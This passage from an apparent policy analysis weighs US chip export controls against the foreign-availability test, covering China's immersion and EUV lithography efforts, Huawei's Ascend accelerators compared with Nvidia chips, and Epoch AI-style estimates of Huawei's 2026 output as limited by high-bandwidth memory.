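The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December. A Taiwanese news report of December 5 said Congress was trying to include it in the defence bill and vote before the year-end recess (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Two days earlier, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, counted three export-control bills in that group and described a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips as the most important. Scott's support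 is therefore better evidence about the chip ban than about the MATCH Act.

### China's immersion machines

If the allies do stop selling, China's supply will depend on what it can make itself. On July 27, 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion DUV machines. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Nearly everything known about the machines comes from two anonymous sources who spoke to The Information and one who spoke to Reuters. Aishengna has no website and did not respond to questions.

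Corporate records confirm that two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of seven billion yuan, about $1 billion. It shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked start-up whose prototype SMIC began testing in 2025. The Reuters source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company.

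The Information named SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers and reported planned output of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters said deliveries were planned for later in the year, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Either way, the machines went into testing, and factories can take months to approve a new tool for production.

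ASML expected to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Aishengna's planned output equals 4% of ASML's in the first year and about 12% in the second, if ASML uses all its new capacity. China's own purchases are a better comparison, since China does not need to supply the rest of the world. It imported an average of 45 DUV machines a year from 2021 to 2024, so twenty Chinese machines a year would be a substantial addition if they worked as well as imported ones.

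The Chinese machines probably do not match ASML's. The Reuters source said the machine was far from matching ASML's competing models. The Financial Times had earlier compared Yuliangsheng's prototype with the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in about 2008. The makers have not published speed or overlay figures, so outsiders cannot check either comparison. JPMorgan's analysts pointed out that making a handful of machines is not the same as making ones that stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

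The machine is also not entirely Chinese. The Information's sources said that some critical parts came from Japan and that late deliveries by suppliers had limited output in 2026. In September the Financial Times, also citing anonymous sources, reported that the machine Yuliangsheng had helped develop used projection lenses from Zeiss. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report and Zeiss's statement that it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

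It is unclear how Zeiss lenses could have reached a Chinese toolmaker. If they came out of old ASML machines, China would be using up one lithography machine to build another, which would limit how far production could grow. If intermediaries bought them, better enforcement might cut the supply. The MATCH Act would also restrict parts for Chinese toolmakers, so it could reduce Aishengna's output as well as ASML's sales.

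Huawei's involvement also gives reason to expect China's DUV lithography machine to improve. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei was acting as project manager for the country's DUV effort, which requires thousands of vendors and customers to coordinate. Huawei is also testing the machine on its own production lines. Toolmakers find most of a machine's faults only when a factory runs real wafers on it, and Chinese chipmakers used to avoid domestic lithography machines.

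### SMEE's claims

In November 2026, SMEE showed a new generation of machines for front-end work (making the circuits on the wafer) and advanced packaging (joining finished chips together). It claimed that more than 90% of the key components in the front-end machines came from Chinese suppliers and that the equipment was moving into volume production, as reported in DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

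All of this comes from the company itself, and it does not establish that SMEE has a working immersion machine. Front-end lithography also includes much older types of machine, which use 365 nm, 248 nm or 193 nm light without immersion and which chipmakers still buy for less demanding layers. Such a machine could easily be 90% Chinese without helping anyone make a 7 nm chip.

SMEE's record suggests caution about counting it as a supplier of advanced lithography machines. Its most advanced shipping product was a dry 193 nm machine for 90 nm chips. Tom's Hardware described that model as in mass production by May 2025, although the AI Futures Project found negligible sales. In December 2023 a shareholder announced that SMEE had built a machine for 28 nm chips, then deleted the post. Two years later SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a 248 nm machine with a resolution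 of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. Most of its commercial success has been in chip packaging, where features are much larger.

### EUV prototypes and light sources

China's EUV work is at an earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year, which produced EUV light but no working chips. Reuters's sources said that the team had used parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and that it could hardly have succeeded without former ASML employees. The official target was to make chips with the machine by 2028, but the sources thought 2030 more realistic. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has since confirmed that China is developing EUV, though not what the programme has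 achieved.

An EUV source fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, turning them into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good EUV mirror absorbs about 30% of the light. Only about 3% is left after ten mirrors, so the source has to be powerful.

ASML's production EUV light sources deliver about 600 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method, which uses an electrical discharge. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype that, according to company specifications, produced more than 15 watts and could run for over 100 hours (EconoTimes, *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026). The company claimed that 90% of the source was Chinese and estimated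 that mass production was three to five years away (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026).

If power were the only limit, a machine that exposed 200 wafers an hour with a 600-watt source would expose five with a 15-watt one. A weak source can still be useful for research or for inspecting masks. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, said that a Korean company could truthfully claim to have printed a pattern with its own EUV source, but that this would mean little for commercial chip production. Ahn also suspected that China publicised its prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions were pointless. If he is right, the target country is itself making a foreign availability argument, which is a good reason not to rely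 on announcements alone.

### Forecasts and the July announcement

The AI Futures Project forecast when Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips and Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips would be in large-scale commercial use. It estimated both dates in two ways, each based on ASML's history.

One method used the time the industry took to reach 7 nm production. Commercial 7 nm production with immersion machines began in 2018, 30 years after the first DUV research tool. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032, and a similar calculation from SMEE's first 248 nm machine gives 2038. The other method compared China's best machine, a 2025 prototype, with older ASML models. The group judged it to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML produced the NXT:1980Di eight years after those machines, and 7 nm production began 11 years after them, so at the same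 pace China would reach this stage between 2033 and 2036. For EUV, the first method gave a range of 2038 to 2044 and the second gave 2037 to 2039.

Production of the Chinese immersion machine began a month later. Five machines in testing are far short of the large-scale 7 nm production that the forecast was about, though ChinaTechNews.com presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters. They already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, so production began at most a year ahead of a schedule they had taken into account.

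The July reports hardly change the calculation either. ASML took seven years to get from the NXT:1950i of 2008 to the NXT:1980Di, and ten to reach commercial 7 nm production. If Aishengna's 2026 machine matches the NXT:1950i, adding those gaps to 2026 gives a range of 2033 to 2036, the same as before.

The method itself is open to more serious doubts. It rests on the experience of one company, ASML, which had to discover what would work, whereas Chinese engineers can take apart the finished product. They also have more state money and a larger guaranteed market than ASML had, as well as AI systems to help with software and simulation. The forecasters discussed all these advantages and described their dates as starting points to be adjusted. But Chinese toolmakers have weaker suppliers and less experienced customers.

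Other forecasts vary widely. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have entirely domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. The Korean experts Jo interviewed doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. The two EUV predictions are compatible, because ASML had "pre-commercial" EUV machines for 13 years before chipmakers used them in production. For immersion DUV, Patel's date has looked more plausible since July, provided that "entirely domestic" allows for modest performance. The Japanese parts and German lenses still count against it.

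### Etching, deposition and cleaning

Chinese companies are much stronger in other chipmaking tools than in lithography. China's semiconductor industry association reported that domestic equipment made up 35% of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The domestic share was above 40% for etching and for deposition (adding thin films of material to the wafer), 25% for measuring equipment and 18% for lithography. Most of the lithography share came from machines for older chips and packaging.

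Naura, which makes etching, deposition and cleaning tools, became the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker in 2025. Its revenue for the first nine months of that year was 27.1 billion yuan, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020. AMEC, widely thought to be the company behind BIS's 2015 finding on etchers, increased its sales by more than 30%. ACM Research, which specialises in cleaning tools, had sales of $901 million.

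Etching and deposition tools also need great precision, but they do not depend on a unique set of lenses or a single light source. Chipmakers buy many different models of them for different steps, so a new company has more easy steps to start with than it would in lithography, and can move on to harder ones later.

Market shares are imperfect evidence of quality, however, because a factory may buy a Chinese tool that it would not otherwise have chosen. Since the end of 2025 the Chinese government has required factories to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic companies, and American controls have removed some foreign competitors. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several large Chinese companies, including Naura, jointly called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

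### The four criteria, tool by tool

| Tools | Available-in-fact | Non-US source | Sufficient quantity | Comparable quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's older immersion machines | Yes, for buyers the Dutch government approves | Yes, but with American parts | Yes, while sales continue | Yes |
| Chinese immersion machines | Probably (anonymous sources) | Yes, with Japanese and reportedly German parts | Uncertain | No, on present evidence (anonymous sources) |
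| Chinese EUV machines | No | Prototype built partly from foreign components (anonymous sources) | No | No |
| Chinese lithography for older chips and packaging | Yes | Yes (the 90% local content is SMEE's claim) | Yes for packaging, doubtful for front-end work | Likely for packaging, unproven for front-end work |
| Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools | Yes | Mostly | Probably for older chips | Depends on the machine |

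Whether there are enough Chinese immersion machines is hard to judge because Part 768 counts only military needs. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of Aishengna's first five machines can make 3,000 exposures a day and each wafer needs 30. Together they could process 500 wafers a day. That is very little for China's chip industry, but it might cover much of what the armed forces need for their own equipment. BIS would need its own estimate of military demand. But a foreign availability claim based on these machines would probably fail on quality before anyone had to settle the quantity.

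In etching, deposition and cleaning, foreign availability depends on how narrowly BIS defines the item. There would be a good case that Chinese companies can supply many of the tools used to make older chips, but a weaker one for the most advanced types, such as cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The MATCH Act names these among the tools it would always cover. The bill only presumes that other tools on the control list are covered, and officials could exempt one that China already makes well enough and in high volume.

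The origin of parts could complicate even the stronger cases. Naura and AMEC do not publish enough about their components for an outsider to tell how many of their tools they could build without American or allied parts. ACM Research does most of its business through a subsidiary in Shanghai but has its headquarters in California, so BIS would first have to decide whether its tools come from a foreign source.

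## How Chinese AI accelerators compare in performance

The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's newest chip for training AI models, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H200 and about one-seventeenth that of Nvidia's latest chip, Rubin. But it is still well above the level at which American export controls on AI chips begin. Whether the 950DT is of comparable quality therefore depends on which American chip it is compared with.

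### Working out TPP

TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. TPP excludes the speedup from "sparsity", a way of skipping zeros that lets chipmakers advertise figures twice as high.

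Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same processor and differ mainly in memory. Each performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

With 8-bit numbers they perform twice as many operations, each half as long, so the score stays the same.

Entry 3A090 covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones that pack a lot of performance into a small area. For a chip of the H20's size, a lower tier starts at 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay just under that line, at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

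148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech to Huawei's annual conference, put the 950DT at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,000 × 8 = 8,000

The older Ascend 910C scores higher. Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that a system of 384 of them delivers up to 300,000 trillion operations a second, which works out to 781 trillion per chip. He did not give the bit length, but Huawei's researchers have published a similar figure for 16-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, the 910C has a TPP of about 12,500.

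The new chip scores a third less than the old one, and Huawei's own projections also suggest that it is slower at training. Xu expected a system of 8,192 950DTs to train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system, although it has 21 times as many chips. Each new chip would therefore do about 80% as much training work as an old one. For inference (running a finished model), he expected a 26.5-fold gain, or about 24% more per chip, with the help of 4-bit numbers. Huawei gave the 950 series faster links between chips and added 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that the 910C lacks. Customers may well prefer the new chip despite its lower TPP, which does not account for the faster links.

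### Memory, links and power

The figures below are mostly the makers' own maximums. The 910C's memory figures come from Huawei's researchers, and Rubin's power comes from press reports.

| Chip | Date of figures | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth to other chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia H200 | 2023 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 700 W |
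| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 2,370 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 400 W |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 36,000 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1,000 W |
| Nvidia Rubin | January 2026 | 140,000 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | Up to 2,300 W |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s | Not stated |
| Ascend 950DT | September 2025 | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s | Not stated |

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is generating an answer. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each one the chip has to read the relevant part of the model from memory. If it has to read 40 GB per token, a 950DT serving one user could produce at most 100 tokens a second, an H200 120 and a Rubin 550. The 950DT is close to the H200 by this measure, and so is the H20, despite its very low TPP.

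Training depends much more on arithmetic, so the 950DT's low TPP is a bigger disadvantage there. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that industry analysts considered the 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 "by some measures". That is hard to defend for computing power, but it is true of memory, and the 950DT has more than twice the H200's bandwidth for exchanging data with other chips.

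### Linking thousands of weaker chips

China Daily quoted Xu as saying in 2025 that a single Huawei chip lagged behind Nvidia's because sanctions kept Huawei from using TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei compensates by using more chips and connecting them better.

When many chips train one model, each does part of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. Huawei builds what it calls a supernode, or SuperPoD, in which every chip has a fast connection to the rest and software can treat them all as one large computer. Nvidia does something similar with 72 chips in a single rack, using copper cables. According to Xu, copper can connect two cabinets at most. Huawei needs to connect far more than that, so it uses optical fibre. The modules at each end of the fibre, which turn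 electrical signals into light and back, use power and can break.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the 384-chip system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 rack but drew about four times as much electricity, or well over twice as much per operation. It put the number of optical modules in the system at about 6,900, or 18 per chip. SemiAnalysis didn't think the higher power use would hold China back much, because the country has plenty of generating capacity.

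The 8,192-chip system would fill 160 cabinets on 1,000 square metres of floor, and 32 of those cabinets would hold only communications equipment. Xu boasted that it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, a single Rubin rack planned for late 2026, but it would also have 56.8 times as many chips. By those numbers, each Nvidia chip would have about 8.5 times the computing power of each Huawei chip. Even that understates the gap, because Nvidia was then counting each Rubin package as two chips.

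More chips also mean more breakdowns. If each chip and its connections failed once every 50,000 hours (an invented figure), a 72-chip system would have a failure about once a month, and an 8,192-chip system would have one every six hours. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Matching the computing power of those H100s would take about 32,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, so the interruptions would roughly double even if Huawei's chips were just as reliable.

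Xu said Huawei had made its optical connections 100 times more reliable, partly by detecting faults and switching to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. He also claimed a delay of 2.1 microseconds between chips in different cabinets, compared with about 3 microseconds with existing technology. Only Huawei has published these figures.

### Teardowns and benchmarks

TechInsights, which took apart the Huawei phone processor, also examined several samples of the 910C. In October 2025 it reported finding processor dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. The 910C's performance therefore partly reflects Taiwanese and Korean manufacturing, and doesn't show that Chinese factories can make an equally good chip. American controls have since cut Huawei off from those suppliers. The 950 series is a better test because it is the first Huawei AI accelerator with memory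 designed in-house, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

The most detailed benchmark comes from Huawei, whose researchers worked with the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow and published results in June 2025 for DeepSeek's R1 model on the 384-chip system. Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second, with a wait of under 50 milliseconds for each token. DeepSeek had reported broadly similar speeds on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. This is reasonable evidence that the 910C can serve a large model well, although Huawei chose the settings and converted the model to 8-bit integers to suit its chip.

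In early 2025, press reports cited a less favorable estimate, attributed to DeepSeek's researchers, that the 910C had about 60% of the H100's inference performance. Both results could be accurate, because the first came from a large system with carefully tuned software, and a customer with one server and ordinary software would probably do worse. Neither result is much help in estimating the 950DT's performance.

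### Moving away from CUDA

Most AI developers write programs in PyTorch, a free toolkit that hides the details of the chip. On Nvidia hardware, PyTorch runs on top of CUDA, Nvidia's collection of compilers and libraries. Huawei's equivalent is CANN.

Moving a simple program from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend can be easy. A developer installs Huawei's PyTorch extension and sets the program to use the Ascend chip, and the extension passes common operations to CANN. Programs with custom kernels, the short routines that do the heavy arithmetic, are harder to move. AI laboratories write many of these to get more speed out of Nvidia chips, and developers have to rewrite them for the Ascend. They then have to replace the library that moves data between chips, check that the model still gives the same answers, and tune everything again. A rounding difference too small to matter in one calculation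 can ruin a training run that repeats it for weeks.

Differences in number formats cause extra work. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 950 series can process directly but the 910C cannot. Xu also said that Huawei had redesigned the 950 series to combine two styles of programming, including SIMT, which resembles the way Nvidia's chips work. That should make kernels written for Nvidia's chips easier to convert.

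Huawei has tried to attract developers by giving its software away. Huawei (2026) announced in a press release that it had fully open-sourced CANN, which now supports PyTorch and vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. According to the IEEE Communications Society, Huawei also planned to spend 15 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) a year for five years on open-source computing and its developer community.

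Huawei's developer community is still small. The company reported 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Nvidia counts millions, but its figure includes everyone who has registered, so the gap in active developers is smaller than the two figures imply. China's other chipmakers have their own software, which splits the market further. Gao Linli, an executive at the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, complained that adapting to each vendor's tools costs developers too much (China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026)).

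When assessing foreign availability, two chips with the same TPP may therefore not be substitutes for a customer with years of CUDA code. But most of the work of switching comes at the start. A large company that serves one model to millions of people can spend months adapting it to a new chip, then run the adapted model on every chip of that type it buys.

### Models trained and served on Chinese chips

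Several organisations have trained large models on Ascend chips, and the best-documented examples come from Huawei. In April 2025 it described Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which it trained on 8,192 Ascend chips. A month later it described a model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The second run used 30% of the chips' theoretical computing power. Meta reached about 40% when it trained Llama 3 on H100s, but Huawei's model had a design that is harder to run efficiently, so the chips may explain little of the difference.

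Outside customers' training runs are better evidence than Huawei's own, because Huawei had a strong incentive to make its chips work and its engineers could get help from the people who designed them. China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a model with a trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips, and the AI company Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Both companies were advertising their independence from American hardware, and training an image generator is a much smaller job than training a leading language model.

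In August 2025 the Financial Times reported the best-known failure, citing people familiar with the matter. It said DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips after encouragement from the authorities, but could not complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. The sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and weak software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

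This looks like stronger evidence than Huawei's successes, because DeepSeek has one of the most capable engineering teams in China and would have gained politically from succeeding. But the sources were anonymous, and the attempt predated the 950 series.

A year later, leading Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training but used more domestic chips to run their models, The Straits Times reported in September 2026. DeepSeek was planning to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. On TPP alone, that is equal to about 81,000 H200s or 9,100 Rubins. DeepSeek's plan to use Chinese chips on this scale suggests that they are adequate for inference.

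### The September 2026 roadmap

Huawei presented its latest plans in Shanghai on September 17, 2026. Some of the products already had customers, while others were more than a year away.

| Product | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 384-chip 910C supernode | On sale since March 2025 |
| Ascend 950 supernode | In commercial use, according to Huawei |
| 8,192-chip version of the 950 supernode | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
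| Ascend 960DT | Planned for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early |
| Ascend 960PR | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| 4,096-chip 960 supernode | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 (air-cooled) and the fourth (liquid-cooled) |
| Ascend 970 and 980 | Planned for 2028 and 2029 |

The reports disagree about how much of the new hardware customers have. Huawei said it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to more than 370 customers but, according to AsiaOne, gave no breakdown. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) describes these as 910C systems, whereas 董's *华为全联接大会* (2026) describes them as 950 systems. TechNode's version seems more likely, because Huawei had already deployed more than 300 of the 910C systems a year earlier, and the 950 machine it showed publicly in July 2026 had only 1,024 chips.

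Customers can also rent the 950. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gave September 30 as the launch date in China and November 30 for the rest of the world. Huawei has delayed selling the chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

The 960 would be a large step forward. Huawei said that a supernode of 4,096 chips would deliver up to 8 exaflops, or 8 million trillion 8-bit operations a second. That comes to about 1,950 trillion per chip and a TPP of about 15,600, nearly the same as that of Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. Huawei would be about five years behind Nvidia on this measure. The plan for the 970 implies a TPP of 32,000 in 2028, a little below that of Nvidia's B200 from 2024.

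In the new supernode, Huawei also puts the optical parts right beside the processor instead of in separate plug-in modules, which it says saves more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts for each of the 4,096 chips. Huawei promised 99.8% availability, or about 17 hours of downtime a year. Li (2026), in *Huawei Connect 2026*, reported that the company designed the system for models of up to 10 trillion parameters, but nobody outside Huawei has yet trained one on it.

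In 2025 Xu promised a 960 supernode with 15,488 chips, so 4,096 is a 74% cut. 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays the view that shortages of chips and memory caused the cut, which is plausible but not certain. Shilov still lists a 15,488-chip cluster with 120 exaflops. That is about 7,700 trillion operations per second per chip, which fits the 4-bit speed planned for the 970, so the figure may belong to a later system. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, warned that some of Huawei's numbers still needed confirmation from a datasheet. The 960 hardly counts toward a finding of foreign availability in 2026, because nobody could buy one.

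### Does a slower chip count as comparable?

Part 768 starts from the characteristics in the control list. For AI chips the main one is a TPP of 4,800, which both the 910C and the 950DT comfortably exceed. They also do the same job as Nvidia's chips in a broadly similar way. The regulation compares "performance thresholds", which suggests that an item has to meet a threshold rather than match the best product. On this reading, a Chinese chip can be of comparable quality even if the best American one is 17 times faster, just as a Chinese etcher that met the 65-nanometre threshold was enough in 2015.

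Supporters of the controls would answer that BIS can also consider any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. BIS wants to keep China's military from getting advanced AI, and an organisation with more computing power can train larger models and run more copies of them. If American laboratories move to Rubin while Chinese ones use the 950DT, the control is still holding China back, regardless of the threshold. Maintainability and service life may also count against the Chinese chips, if the reports of unstable training runs are right.

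Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley, quoted in The Straits Times, argued that the "effective gap" was narrowing because the performance of the whole system matters most. He is partly right, which complicates the arguments on both sides. A chipmaker can get EUV performance from older lithography machines only through slow and costly multipatterning, but two 950DTs can do much of the work of one H200 if the buyer accepts the extra power use, space and faults. Because buyers can make up for lower quality with more chips, the quality test partly merges with the quantity test.

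The answer therefore depends heavily on which American chip is being compared. The 950DT's hardware is plainly comparable to the H20's or better. The case that it is comparable to the H200 is good for inference but unproven for training. No Chinese chip on sale is comparable to Blackwell or Rubin in any ordinary sense, and it would be strange to decontrol both because a Chinese chip had passed 4,800.

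BIS could deal with this by raising the threshold, as it might have done with etchers. It moved in that direction in January 2026, when it agreed to consider licences for China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s, which includes the H200. If the Ascend 960 arrives as planned, its TPP will be under the limit, but its memory will be faster than that of any chip eligible under that policy, since Xu promised twice the 950's bandwidth, or about 8 TB/s.

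## How many AI accelerators China can make

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI accelerators in 2026, according to the median estimate of the research institute Epoch AI. Together, these chips will have about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia's own output that year. Huawei might still meet the legal test of sufficient quantity, because under Part 768, only the needs of China's armed forces count.

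### From wafers to H100 equivalents

A chip factory prints many copies of a processor on one wafer and then cuts them apart. Each piece is a die. Huawei's 910C and 950 chips both contain two processor dies, with memory beside them in the same package, so the number of finished chips a year is:

wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ 2

Every chip also needs memory, and a shortage of it can keep output well below this number.

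*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), forecasts that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei's accelerators would need at most 20,000 of them. This example assumes that Huawei uses all 20,000 for the Ascend 950. Epoch AI puts each die at about 400 square millimetres, so about 143 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

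SMIC does not publish its yields. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%. If defects land at random, yield falls exponentially as dies get larger:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

The phone processor's yield implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate about 35% of the 950's dies would work. Epoch AI also assumes that 20% of chips fail in packaging. The answer is then:

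20,000 × 12 × 143 × 0.35 × 0.8 ÷ 2 ≈ 4.8 million chips

The 950 has a TPP of 8,000 and the H100 has 15,800, so each 950 counts as about half an H100. Multiplying that ratio by the number of chips gives a total of about 2.4 million H100 equivalents.

Huawei cannot make nearly that many chips because it lacks enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies will supply enough HBM in 2026 for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips.

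| Case | Chips the wafers allow | Chips the Chinese HBM allows | Output in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.8 million | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Yield of 20% | 2.7 million | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Yield of 50% | 6.9 million | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Twice as much HBM | 4.8 million | 480,000 | 240,000 |
| Unlimited HBM | 4.8 million | No limit | 2.4 million |

In this example yield would have to drop below 2% before it mattered more than memory.

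The memory figure depends heavily on timing. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was expected to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that production grows over the year and that a memory wafer takes five months to end up in a finished chip. Without these assumptions, its estimate for 2026 would be four times as high.

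The same arithmetic helps explain why Huawei replaced the 910C with a chip that has a lower TPP. The 910C's dies are about 665 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, a wafer would give about 14 working 910C dies or 50 working 950 dies. Before packaging losses, that is enough for seven 910Cs, which together match the computing power of 5.6 H100s, or 25 of the newer chips, which together match almost 13. McGuire suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that the drop in performance could mean Chinese factories are struggling. They may well be, but the smaller die was also a sensible response, since it more than doubles the computing power Huawei gets from each wafer.

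### How Huawei gets to 1.5 million

Most of Huawei's chips in 2026 will use something other than Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's breakdown, with each chip converted by the method above, looks like this:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
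| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 340,000 |

The 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the kind found in phones and laptops. It moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the HBM in the 950DT. The lower bandwidth is a serious disadvantage when a model is generating an answer. It matters less during prefill, when the model processes the user's prompt, because prefill needs more arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and saves its HBM for the 950DT.

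Epoch AI calls its estimate of how much HBM was smuggled to China highly speculative. It looked at two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggled HBM there, treated their unusually high revenue as sales of smuggled memory, and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte.

The stockpile is better documented. Patel and colleagues reported that China had bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Of these, 11.4 million came directly from Samsung, which sent seven million in the month between the US announcing controls on December 2, 2024, and exporters having to comply. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so these could supply at most about 1.45 million chips.

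These components added a lot to Huawei's output, but they aren't evidence that China can make accelerators by itself. Part 768 accepts inventories as evidence of quantity, so a claimant could cite the stockpile, but Huawei can use each component only once. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out by the end of the year. To replace the computing power of the 430,000 910Cs, Huawei would need about 670,000 more 950DTs in 2027, nearly three times as many as Chinese HBM can support in 2026.

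### Are wafers short too?

Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC was no longer the bottleneck. They estimated its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei was also building its own factories. On the assumptions above, making the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's breakdown requires only about 4,500 wafers a month.

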